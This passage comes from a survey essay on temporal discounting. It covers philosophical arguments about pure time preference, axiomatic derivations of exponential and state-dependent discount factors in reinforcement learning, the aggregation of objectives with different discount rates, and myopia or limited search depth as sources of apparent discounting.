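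Choices over time can sometimes separate p from q. Two agents may both have weights of 1/(1 + 0.25t) on day 0, one because of an unknown hazard and the other because it cares less about later rewards. On day 30, the first waits for the 110 dollars and the second takes the 100. This test fails with exponential weights, because an agent that faces a known 5% risk each day makes the same choice every day as a risk-free agent with a γ of 0.95. To tell them apart, one would have to guarantee the payments, which would make the first agent stop discounting but not the second.

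### Is a date a reason?

Without the risk, only pure time preference remains. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2024) examines three kinds. Near bias is a preference for having pleasures soon and pains later, relative to the present. Future bias is a preference for having pains in the past and pleasures in the future, and it doesn't affect how an agent weighs one future date against another. Uncentred bias favours some dates over others, whether they are past, present or future. Podgorski's example is Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. Pain feels no worse to him on Mondays than on other days, but he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday than with anaesthetic on Monday.

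Garfield's discount weights are tied to fixed dates, unlike the sliding weights of a near-biased agent. He is therefore time-consistent, and no trader can exploit him by waiting for his preferences to change. Any flaw in Garfield must be something other than a preference reversal.

Henry Sidgwick and Derek Parfit both thought there was something wrong with such preferences. Sidgwick held that next year's feelings should matter to a person as much as the next minute's, if the person could be equally sure of them. Parfit discussed a man who didn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and objected that his concern depended on a "purely positional" property. Podgorski sets out the argument roughly like this:

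1. A rational agent's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences. A difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another.
2. The date of a pleasure or pain is an arbitrary difference.
3. So it is irrational to prefer one date to another for its own sake.

One can reject the first premise by denying that basic preferences need reasons. David Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A less extreme reply is that a preference without a reason is permissible as long as nothing counts against it. Callender illustrates this with someone choosing whether to go to the opera this month or next. If the two evenings are equally good, it seems harmless to prefer the earlier one.

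The second premise is also open to doubt. Suppose a person's life goes better when they get what they want. Garfield wants to avoid pain on Mondays, so avoiding it on Mondays is better for him, and this gives him a reason. Podgorski concedes that it is odd for a preference to justify itself. But the conclusion follows from a common theory of well-being, even with many of its usual refinements.

Some philosophers argue instead that time-biased agents are imprudent, because they choose what is worse for them overall. Podgorski thinks this adds little. Rationality doesn't seem to require people to care only about their own good, since that would rule out caring about others or about art. If Garfield can rationally care about things besides his own good, a critic needs a separate reason why he can't rationally care about Mondays, which leads back to the claim that his preference is arbitrary.

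The axioms of expected utility do not supply the missing premise, because the undiscounted maximiser, the exponential discounter and Garfield can all satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Those axioms rule out conflicts between preferences, while the complaint against Garfield is that one of his preferences lacks support. Podgorski leaves readers to decide whether such preferences are obviously irrational or only strange. If they are obviously irrational, several popular theories of reasons are wrong.

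If the argument from arbitrariness works, it also counts against the exponential discounter. That agent never changes its mind, but with γ = 0.9 it would accept 9.1 units of pleasure now instead of 10 one step later, with no risk involved. The argument therefore can't show that exponential discounting is better than hyperbolic discounting, because it would rule out both.

### Caring less about a more distant self

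In the best-known defence of near bias, Parfit, Jeff McMahan and Richard Pettigrew suggest that people may care less about their future selves as their psychological links to those selves weaken. These links include memories, intentions and shared values.

This kind of discounting is unlikely to be exponential. Podgorski reports an argument for this by Arif Ahmed, based on links that fade at different speeds. If half of a person's links fade by 10% a year and half by 50%, the person has the same weights as the couple with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Links to the future start afresh from each new present, so these are sliding weights, and they can cause reversals.

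Podgorski doubts that weaker links to a future self justify discounting at all. A student may pass through a phase of unfamiliar beliefs and then return to the old ones, so the student may now have more in common with a later self than with an earlier one. In another example, a patient named Jekyll needs a painful operation and must take a pill that removes his memories and alters his character for a day. The operation would take one hour before he takes the pill or two hours while he is under its influence. If weak links were a strong enough reason to care less, Jekyll should choose the two hours. Podgorski thinks he should clearly choose the one hour, and this seems right, because both selves want to avoid pain even if they don't share the same projects.

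### Callender's defence of discounting

Callender thinks the line between pure and impure time preference is less useful than philosophers suppose. He once drove a car so unreliable that he never filled its tank, because he didn't expect it to last. A philosopher would call this a concern about the car, not about time. But a creature with no such concerns, including the ageing and mortality he raises against time invariance, would be very unlike a human. Whether it ought to discount may tell people little about what they ought to do.

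Callender compares time with space. People care how far they live from a rubbish dump because of the smell, and nobody looks for a "pure" preference about distance. Economists don't measure a person's rate of spatial discounting and treat it as a trait. Callender suggests treating delay the same way, as something that matters for different reasons in different situations.

Researchers have linked steep hyperbolic discounting to addiction, debt and poor health, and some have considered treating it. Callender replies that steep discounting may be entirely rational for people who face high mortality, scarce meals or unsafe housing. Treating their impatience would then not change the conditions that cause it.

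His case is persuasive for the weights people use on a given day, but less so for reversals. Sozou's paper is among the works he cites in support, but the agent in it keeps its plans. In Jevons's terms, the dangers of a hard life lower p, which expected utility theory already allows for, whether or not q should be 1. By Halevy's theorem, an agent that discounts only for such dangers and learns from what happens will be time-consistent. The dangers alone therefore don't justify a person in dropping a plan without learning anything new.

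### From temporal neutrality to exponential weights

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* tries to give exponential discounting a philosophical basis. Temporal neutrality is the view that the timing of a benefit has no importance of its own. The paper splits it into two principles, using a distinction drawn by the philosopher John McTaggart in 1908 between two ways of locating events in time:

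- **Tensed neutrality:** It doesn't matter whether an event is past, present or future. The paper takes this to imply time consistency, because an agent's preferences shouldn't change merely because the present has moved.
- **Tenseless neutrality:** It doesn't matter where an event falls on the calendar. The paper takes this to imply time invariance, because moving both the rewards and the present by a year should change nothing.

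The argument then follows Callender's version, using stationarity and the axioms about dated rewards to derive exponential weights. Near bias with hyperbolic weights violates the first principle, and Garfield violates the second.

Even an agent that discounts by 90% a day passes both tests of neutrality about time, because both principles leave it free to care about the gap between two rewards. Sidgwick and John Rawls meant by neutrality the stronger claim that a mere difference in date is no reason to care less about a reward. An exponential discounter with γ below 1 treats the date itself as a reason, so someone who accepts neutrality in Rawls's sense shouldn't discount at all. Anyone who rejects this stronger neutrality needs a separate reason to accept the two weaker principles.

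The paper proposes a stricter condition to close this gap. As printed, the formula requires an agent who is indifferent between two outcomes arriving on the same date to remain indifferent if both arrive on any other date. Every exponential discounter satisfies that. The formula needs to express the stronger requirement in the paper's example, that an agent who prefers a red car to a blue one must still prefer it if the blue car comes today and the red one in a hundred years. This requirement does rule out discounting, but the paper accepts that defending it would probably mean giving up Hume's view of preferences, which most economists share.

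The weaker derivation also has difficulties, because calendar dates matter to people with birthdays and limited lifespans. The paper favours a reply by Katie Steele, who would include such concerns in the utility of the outcome, so that champagne on one's birthday is a different good from champagne the day after. This protects time invariance, but the same reasoning would make Garfield's pain on Monday a different outcome from his pain on Tuesday. Any set of fixed-date weights could then pass as neutral. Preventing this requires a rule about which dates may change an outcome's value, which expected utility theory does not supply.

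The axioms about dated rewards also don't determine the discount rate. An agent with a γ of 0.8 and utility u ranks single rewards the same way as one with a γ of 0.64 and utility u², because the second agent's values are the squares of the first's. Choices between gambles could fix the utility scale, but only if the agent maximises expected discounted utility, which the derivation doesn't establish. The derivation also covers only one reward at a time, so it doesn't show that an agent should add up the rewards in a stream.

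### When tastes change but the discount schedule doesn't

The derivation assumes that an agent's tastes stay the same. Governments can't rely on this, because officials with different aims succeed one another under the same official discount rates. Webb asks what an institution commits itself to by using one discount schedule throughout. In his model, the decision-maker at each date applies the same sliding weights to their own current utility function, as if they would hold office forever.

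Suppose a city can improve a plot of land either for the next ten years or for the fifteen years after that. At the constant discount rate of 2% a year used in the United States, the first period has a weight of 1 − 1.02^(−10) = 0.18 and the second has a weight of 1.02^(−10) − 1.02^(−25) = 0.21. An official who thinks a park would be an improvement will therefore choose the second period. A successor who thinks a car park would be an improvement, and faces the same choice in their own first year, will also choose the second period.

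Webb calls this property time tradeoff invariance. It means the comparison between two periods depends only on how far away they are, once each official's own tastes determine what is better. Given some basic axioms, it holds exactly when the institution uses one fixed schedule of sliding weights. The discount rate is constant if the institution also satisfies time tradeoff consistency, which requires two calendar periods that matter equally today to matter equally at any later date.

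The United Kingdom's schedule lacks the second property. The rate is 3.5% a year for delays of up to 30 years, 3% for delays of 31 to 75 years and 2.5% after that. Suppose a project could bring a benefit worth 100 in year 40 or 103.2 in year 41, and each rate applies to the years in its own band. An official today would discount the extra year at 3% and choose to wait. Twenty years later, an official using the same schedule would discount that year at 3.5% and choose the earlier benefit.

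Webb says time tradeoff invariance justifies using a fixed schedule. His theorem shows what an institution accepts when it uses one, but not why it should accept this. Comparing dates with uncertain events reveals the missing premise. Let D(t) be the probability that the randomly picked date falls at t or later. If an expected utility maximiser learned that the date wasn't before day 30, it would divide the remaining probabilities by D(30), keeping their proportions. An agent that satisfies time tradeoff invariance starts again from D(0) on day 30, as if it had learned nothing. The two procedures agree for every date only if D(s + t) = D(s) × D(t), which makes the weights exponential.

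## A walk along a cliff that no constant discount factor can describe

So far, each discounting agent has set its weights by delay or by date. Pitis describes an agent whose discounting depends on where it is and what it does. It walks for ever along a cliff with three parallel paths. At each step it can stay on its path or step down one level, but it can't climb back up. These are its utilities:

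| Starting path | Route | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Stay for ever | 100 |
| Middle | Stay for ever | 0 |
| Middle | Step down at once | 80 |
| Middle | Stay for one step, then step down | 70 |
| High | Stay for ever | 50 |
| High | Step down at once, and again at the next step | 70 |
| High | Stay for one step, then step down twice | 60 |

These preferences look rational, since the low path is the best place to be and the agent would rather get there sooner. But no model with one state for each path, a reward for each action and a constant discount factor reproduces these numbers.

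### Why a constant factor fails

In such a model, staying on a path for one step and then following some route is worth R + γ × (the value of that route), where R is the reward for staying. The table then fixes both rewards:

- On the middle path, 70 = R + 80γ, so R = 70 − 80γ.
- On the high path, 60 = R + 70γ, so R = 60 − 70γ.

The reward for staying on the middle path is 10(1 − γ) higher than the reward for staying on the high path. Staying forever on a path with reward R per step is worth R/(1 − γ), so in the model the middle path is worth 10 more than the high path for any γ. With γ = 0.9, the middle path is worth −20 and the high path −30. But the agent's utility is 50 higher for the high path than for the middle path. Changing the unit or zero point of the agent's utilities doesn't fix this, because the model would still rank the two paths in the wrong order.

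A constant discounter is indifferent between staying on a path for one step before leaving and a gamble that lets it leave at once with probability γ and otherwise keeps it there for ever. This probability must be the same on the high and middle paths. But the probabilities needed are 0.5 on the high path, because 60 is halfway between 50 and 70, and 0.875 on the middle path, because 70 is seven eighths of the way from 0 to 80.

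Pitis gives rewards and discount factors that fit every route:

| Action | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| Step from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Step from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

For example, stepping down twice from the high path is worth −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70.

A constant discounter can still imitate this agent's best behaviour. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs rewards that give the best policy its correct value. With γ = 0.9, if we change the reward for staying to −2 on the middle path and −3 on the high path, both agents step down as fast as they can.

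The two agents differ if a rockfall blocks the best route, which goes from the middle path to the low one. The original agent stays on the high path, which it values at 50, because it values moving to the middle path for good at −2. The constant discounter values staying on the high path at −30 and moving to the middle path at −20, so it steps down. Pitis considers this kind of error serious because an agent in a complicated world may never find the best policy and so has to choose among worse ones.

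### Koopmans on separability and stationarity

To see which assumption the cliff agent breaks, one needs to know what leads to a constant factor in the first place. The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied preferences between endless streams of consumption, without any risk. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, reduce his argument to two main axioms:

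- **Separability:** How the agent trades off today's consumption against tomorrow's doesn't depend on what it will consume after that.
- **Stationarity:** If two streams begin with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving everything else forward by one period doesn't change which stream the agent prefers.

The diner who dislikes eating pizza twice in a row violates separability, because whether pizza is a good choice for tomorrow depends on the menu for the day after.

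With some technical conditions, these axioms lead to a discounted sum:

1. Stationarity extends separability from periods 1 and 2 to periods 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and so on. Because these pairs overlap, the agent's utility can be written as a sum with one term for each period.
2. Stationarity also means that the agent ranks streams in the same way if they all start one period later. The terms for periods 2, 3, 4 and so on must therefore be those for periods 1, 2, 3 and so on, multiplied by a constant.
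3. That constant is γ. It must be below 1, or the far future would never stop mattering.

Koopmans found that his postulates imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. The undiscounted maximiser avoids impatience only because it can't rank some endless streams.

Koopmans's own version required the agent to rank every conceivable stream, which is a flaw because it unexpectedly forces utility to stay within fixed limits. Suppose utility equals consumption, γ is 0.9 and consumption grows by 20% a period. Each discounted term is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times the one before, so the total is infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues remove the flaw by requiring the agent to rank only streams whose distant future has little effect on preferences. If utility were the square root of consumption, the same stream would qualify, because each term would be only 0.986 times the one before.

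The cliff agent satisfies stationarity, since a shared first step rescales everything after it by the same factor. It breaks separability. Suppose it is on the high path and will be on the middle path in two steps. It can spend the spare step on either path:

| What it does after reaching the middle path | Spare step on the high path | Spare step on the middle path |
|---|---|---|
| Steps down to the low path | 60 | 61 |
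| Stays on the middle path for ever | 24 | −2 |

The agent's preference between two ways of spending the first two steps depends on what happens afterwards. Staying on the high path gives a good immediate reward but halves the value of everything later, which matters only if something good follows.

### Axioms for an agent that acts

Koopmans's streams contain no chance events and no decisions along the way. Pitis therefore starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and adds three:

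- **Irrelevance of unrealisable actions:** If two policies would produce the same behaviour and the same chances of every outcome from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- **Dynamic consistency:** The agent ranks plans for what to do after an action in the same way before and after taking the action.
- **Horizon continuity:** If the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the value approaches that of never switching as n grows.

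Pitis describes horizon continuity as a mild form of impatience. The undiscounted maximiser with the growing reward breaks it.

The recursion then follows in three steps:

1. Fix a state s and an action a. The agent can rank the plans that might follow a, and gambles between those plans, either before or after it acts.
2. By dynamic consistency, the two rankings are the same.
3. An expected utility function is unique except for its unit and zero point. The value before acting must therefore be a constant plus a positive multiple of the expected value afterwards:

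U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)].

Here Π is the policy the agent follows after a, and s′ is the state it reaches next. The constant R(s, a) is the reward, and the multiple Γ(s, a) is the discount factor. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same for every state and action.

Γ can even exceed 1 for a while, so that what comes next counts for more than the present. Suppose the agent slips down to the middle path half the time when it tries to stay on the high path, and that the factor for trying is 1.2 instead of 0.5. If it steps down to the low path after slipping, the plan's value U satisfies

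U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80),

which gives U = 182.5. An agent that never slipped would collect an infinite total, but the probability of never slipping is zero.

Earlier theorems by R. F. Meyer and Larry Epstein had limited the discount factor to at most 1. They assumed that every sequence of events has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. If a step had a factor above 1, repeatedly adding it to the front of a sequence could push the utility past any bound. Pitis replies that an agent need not value impossible sequences. A chess program, for instance, does not need to rank a game that repeats the same opening move forever.

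This freedom ties the agent's preferences to its environment. If someone repaired the high path so that the agent slipped only one time in ten, each step would multiply the value of the future by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the plan's value would be infinite. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, give a related reason for counting impossible sequences. They judge whether two goals are equivalent by comparing them on all sequences, because a reward that fits only the sequences possible in one environment may produce different behaviour in another.

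*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes work by the economists Stachurski and Zhang, who let the discount factor vary with the state and relax the usual limit, requiring only that it be below 1 on average in the long run.

### Comparisons the agent never faces

Pitis's axioms apply to pairs of a state and a policy, which he calls prospects. He rejects completed journeys as an alternative because they don't show how the agent would have behaved in dangers it happened to avoid. He also rejects policies without a starting state, since one policy may be better than another in one part of the world and worse elsewhere. Using prospects still requires assuming that preferences don't depend on the time or on how the agent reached its present state.

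Pitis admits that preferences between prospects are hard to observe, because an agent only chooses between policies that start from its current state. The axioms also require it to compare being on the high path under one policy with being on the low path under another. To make sense of this, he imagines an agent choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", before it knows where it will start. He adds that the designer of an artificial agent faces a similar choice in reality, because the designer can set the agent's internal state.

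The admission weakens the general theorem more than the cliff example. If utilities in different states couldn't be compared, each state could have its own unit, and changing the units would change the factor for moving between states but not the factor for staying in one, because the unit is the same before and after. The factors of 0.5 and 0.875 come from gambles an agent could really face, between routes that start on the same path. They still differ, so the constant factor fails without any imaginary comparison.

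### When a goal can be expressed as a reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning care about these axioms because of the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. If the reward may depend on the entire history, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to guarantee that a suitable reward exists. The reward at each step is the amount by which that step changes the utility of the agent's history. The harder case is a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

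*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds one axiom, memorylessness, for preferences over finite sequences of transitions between states. The axiom requires that adding the same beginning to two futures doesn't change which one the agent prefers. The result is Pitis's recursion, with a reward and a positive multiplier for each transition.

A plain sum, in which every multiplier is 1, requires a stronger axiom called additivity. Memorylessness fixes only which of two futures the agent prefers after a given beginning, while additivity also fixes how much the difference between them counts inside a larger gamble. The plain sum has no separate discount factor, but it can imitate a constant γ if the process ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, like the blackbird's risk from crows.

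They regard their approach as simpler than Pitis's because it needs fewer assumptions and a smaller set of outcomes. Pitis objects that people often judge a sequence partly by what could have happened, so preferences over sequences may not obey the axioms. The objection has some force, but less than it seems to, because a sequence records that the agent walked along a ledge and a reward can penalise that. The sequence leaves out only what the agent would have done if it had slipped.

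Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, drop the assumption that the agent can see the state of the world. Their preferences range over histories of observations and actions. In place of memorylessness they use an axiom called temporal γ-indifference, which says that an opening step t shrinks the difference between any two futures A and B by a factor γ(t). They express this entirely through gambles. The agent must be indifferent between:

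- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B without t
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A without t

Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 0, t has a reward of 1 and γ(t) is 0.9. Both gambles are then worth (1 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9 ≈ 5.26.

| Theorem | What the agent ranks | Added to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Pairs of a state and a policy | Three axioms, and indifference to the past | Positive, with discounting in the long run |
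| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Sequences of transitions | Memorylessness | Any positive number |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Sequences of transitions | Additivity | Always 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues | Histories of observations and actions | Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1, depending on the step |

Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) is always 1, and to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number. The second equivalence needs a small correction, because a factor of exactly 0 makes the agent indifferent between all futures after that step, which violates memorylessness. For a constant discount factor, the axiom must require the same γ at every step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom in this way.

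These theorems help to explain why no Markov reward can express some goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews a 2021 result by Abel and others, who divided policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones and found that no Markov reward can express some of these divisions. Suppose a patient must take one of two medicines in the morning and the other in the evening. The right evening medicine depends on which one the patient took in the morning, so the goal violates memorylessness. Adding the morning's medicine to the state fixes this. Other goals fail because they require a reward to separate two policies that differ only in states the agent would never reach. No reward can do this, and according to Pitis's axiom on unrealisable actions, no reward should.

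Goals with a hard limit violate the older axioms instead. For example, a courier might maximise profit while keeping the chance of a late delivery at 10% or less. A safe route earns 5 and is never late. A fast route earns 8 but is late 20% of the time, so the courier takes the safe one. If there is a 50% chance that the delivery will be cancelled, the fast route has only a 10% chance of being late and earns 4 on average, against 2.5 for the safe route. The courier therefore switches to the fast route, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that such constrained goals can violate continuity too.

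In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity axiom and consider an agent that won't accept any extra chance of disaster, however small, for any amount of ordinary reward. The agent's reward becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and it compares options on the second number only if they tie on the first. The discount factor becomes a matrix, but it reduces to an ordinary constant factor if γ must be the same for every event.

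Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that an agent can't compare, which some philosophers think is true of justice and mercy. Agents that deliberately choose at random pose another difficulty. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) keeps expected utility, dynamic consistency and variable discount factors, but applies the axioms only to deterministic policies, so all the randomness comes from the environment.

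### Adding a patient and an impatient discounter

The sum of two goals may have no Markov reward, even if each goal has one. The couple with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 had average weights that no single exponential could match. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) poses this problem for one agent with two objectives.

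At each step, the agent either plays or works. Playing gives the play objective a reward of 0.5, which it discounts with γ = 0.5. Working gives the work objective a reward of 0.3, which it discounts with γ = 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

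The agent plays once, intending to work from then on. At the next step it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing for ever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that the trouble doesn't come from these particular numbers. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, as the separate ones do. He also requires Pareto indifference, which means that if every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combination. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights in every state. The contradiction follows:

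1. Take two futures that are equally good for work but not for play. Seen from one step earlier, the difference for play is half as large. Only play contributes to the difference in the sum, so the combined discount factor must be 0.5.
2. Take two futures that are equally good for play but not for work. By the same reasoning, the combined factor must be 0.9.

No factor can be both, so Markov rewards can be combined consistently only if the objectives share a discount factor. One could also avoid this result by giving up an axiom, but giving up dynamic consistency brings back the endless play.

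### What the agent has to remember

Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1 and become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. At the second step, playing once more is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68 and working for ever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent now works, as it planned.

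The agent needs to remember only one number for each objective, the product of that objective's discount factors over the steps taken so far. Pitis describes the agent as having to keep track of past play, which is more than it needs if the factors are constant. The weights then shrink at the same rates whether it plays or works, so it only needs to know how many steps it has taken. The weights at each date are fixed in advance, as they are for a couple who average their weights once at the start. If the factors depend on states and actions, as on the cliff, the number of steps isn't enough, because two histories of the same length can have different products.

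Pitis leaves the combined agent's discount factor open. It could be, for example, the highest of the separate factors, or whatever keeps the weights adding up to 1. The choice rescales the values of all the options after a given history by the same factor, so it never changes what the agent does. It matters only for comparing values across different histories, which the agent never has to do.

A larger difficulty is that the most patient objective gradually outweighs the others. After ten steps, play has less than 0.3% of work's weight. The first self's preferences govern all later choices, even if later selves would value play as highly as the first self did. Pitis calls this a dictatorship of the first period and thinks it is a strong reason not to insist on dynamic consistency over long horizons.

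One compromise is to reset the weights every so many steps. It costs the first self little, because playing once and then working for 30 steps is already worth 3.09 to it, more than working for ever. Another is "historical discounting", in which the agent mixes its inherited weights with fresh ones at each step. Pitis tests this on an agent that gradually comes to value playing once every ten steps:

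| Share of inherited weights | What the agent does | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 90% | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 100% | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With a 90% share, the first self loses about 3% of the value it could have had, and later selves eventually get the occasional play they want.

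## A patient planner that cannot see far ahead

An agent that doesn't care when rewards come and has no fear of losing them can still give later rewards less weight, because it can't tell how much they are worth. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, study an agent that values every date equally but has to imagine a reward to estimate how much it will enjoy it. Its estimates become less reliable as the delay grows, so it gives them less weight. To an outside observer, its choices can look exactly like hyperbolic discounting.

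### Noisy foresight

Suppose the utilities of weekend trips follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance V. The agent imagines a trip at delay t and arrives at a figure s, which is the trip's true utility plus a random error. The error has variance Nt, so it is zero for an immediate trip and its variance grows in proportion to the delay. By Bayes's rule, the agent's best estimate is

μ + (s − μ) × V/(V + Nt)

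= μ + (s − μ)/(1 + αt), where α = N/V.

If the average trip is worth nothing to the agent, μ is 0 and the estimate is s/(1 + αt). The errors average to zero, so a trip with a true utility of u gets an average estimate of u/(1 + αt), which is u times the hyperbolic weight with k = α. Gabaix and Laibson think a μ near zero is often realistic, since good and bad events are both common and even a pleasant event uses up time.

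The agent would instead look like an exponential discounter only if the variance of its errors grew exponentially with the delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the variance would have to be 1.9 times V at a delay of 10 steps and 193 times V at 50. Gabaix and Laibson call the assumptions this requires "heroic".

The agent also reverses its choices. Suppose one trip on day 30 has a true utility of 100 and another on day 31 has a true utility of 110. Let α be 0.25 a day, μ be 0 and the standard deviation of trips' utilities be 100. On day 0 the estimates average 11.8 and 12.6, and about 51% of such agents choose the later trip. On day 30 they know what the first trip is worth, but their estimates of the second average only 88, and 62% choose the first. (Gabaix and Laibson write that all of them would choose it by then. By their own formula some would not, because the second trip is still a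 day away and some agents overestimate it.)

An observer who knows the true utilities can predict this shift, but the agent can't. On day 0 it expects its later estimates to be more accurate but the same on average as its present ones. Its later self will also want the better trip. The agent therefore prefers to leave the choice open and would have to be paid to commit in advance. A naive hyperbolic discounter won't pay for a commitment device either, but only because it wrongly expects to keep its plan. Gabaix and Laibson note that few products exist purely to restrict their buyers' later choices, and that people in experiments will pay little or nothing for such restrictions.

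The model also predicts that a below-average treat can look better the further off it is, which no discount function with falling weights can match. This happens because estimates shrink towards the average, which isn't always zero. If the average treat is worth 1 and α is 0.1, a treat worth 0.5 seems worth 0.75 on average when it is ten steps away.

The explanation works better for experiences than for money. Someone who expects a dollar to be worth about as much next month as today has no reason to shrink its value towards zero. Explaining why that person takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow would require a different source of error.

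### Searching to a fixed depth

A computer program can know the value of every reward and still be unable to examine all the ways of reaching them. A common solution is to search to a fixed depth:

1. Lay out every sequence of actions and outcomes for the next d steps.
2. Add up the rewards in each sequence, and count everything later as zero or replace it with a rough guess.
3. Use backward induction to find the best first action.
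4. Take that action, then search d steps ahead again from the new position.

If the program counts later rewards as zero, it has a constant horizon, like the two-step planner that never stopped. How far ahead it needs to search depends on the problem. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines an "effective planning window" as the smallest depth that guarantees an optimal policy. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari relate the loss in performance from shallower search to features of the rewards and of how actions lead from one state to another.

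Lattimore and Hutter prove a general limit on what an agent can lose through changing weights. Let D(j, k) be the total difference between the weights it uses at steps j and k, added up over all dates from the later of the two steps onwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a naive agent's changes of plan cost its first self at most

ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t).

Here t is the first step from which the first self expects its best policy to bring no more than ε.

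Suppose a program gives date n a weight of 0.9^(n − 1) and searches 44 dates at a time, including the present one. At step 1 it covers dates 1 to 44, and at step 2 it covers dates 2 to 45. Only the weight of date 45 is new, so D(1, 2) = 0.9^44 = 0.0097. The first self gives no weight to dates after 44, so we can set ε to 0 and t to 45. The differences between neighbouring steps add up to 0.096, and D(1, 45) is also 0.096. The program can therefore lose at most 0.19, or about 2% of the maximum of 9.9 units that the first self could collect.

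With a depth of only 10, the limit is 4.5 out of a possible 6.5, so the theorem guarantees very little. For the two-step planner, the limit is 4, although the first self could never collect more than 2. The theorem is most useful for small disturbances, such as rounding errors in weights that would otherwise be time-consistent.

Lattimore and Hutter also show that one can't improve the limit much in general. If every D equals δ, the limit is tδ (the paper prints (t + 1)δ), and they construct a case where the agent loses almost (t − 2)δ. In that case, each self ignores the present step and always plans to start collecting a steady income at the next step, because the income will be very slightly higher.

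### Sampling the tree

Monte Carlo tree search reduces computation further by sampling sequences of actions and concentrating on those that look promising. Lamont and colleagues used it for the agents that chose between 4 points immediately and a six-step route to 1,000 points. They counted a change of plan whenever an agent's action differed from what it had planned one step earlier.

| Weights | Search depth | Samples | Settings tried | Changes of plan |
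|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 | 10,000 | γ from 0.1 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | None |
| Hyperbolic | 10 | 10,000 | k from 1 to 3, in steps of 0.2 | At all 200 steps with k = 1.8, otherwise none |
| Power, 1/t^1.01 | 7 | 100,000 | One | None |

The exponential agents took the small rewards when γ was 0.4 or less and the long route when it was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 the agent switched erratically between the two. Lamont and colleagues attribute this to sampling error, which matters most when two options are nearly equal and can make choices erratic even if the agent's weights don't change.

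The hyperbolic results are harder to interpret. Agents with a k above 1.8 took the long route and those with a lower k took the small rewards, although a higher k should make an agent less patient. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about which values of k cause procrastination.

The power agent needed more samples because the search adds a bonus of fixed size to actions it has seldom tried. By step 200 a reward has only about 0.5% of its original weight, so the bonus can outweigh the differences between options. This problem doesn't arise in the theory. Lamont and colleagues used a smaller bonus and ten times as many samples, and reduced the depth to 7, the minimum at which the agent could still see the prize.

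### Discounting more because the model is wrong

A program that has learned its model of the world from limited data may do better by looking less far ahead, even if it has unlimited computing power. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the task's discount factor, which is used to evaluate policies, from the one the planner uses, which the designer can set lower.

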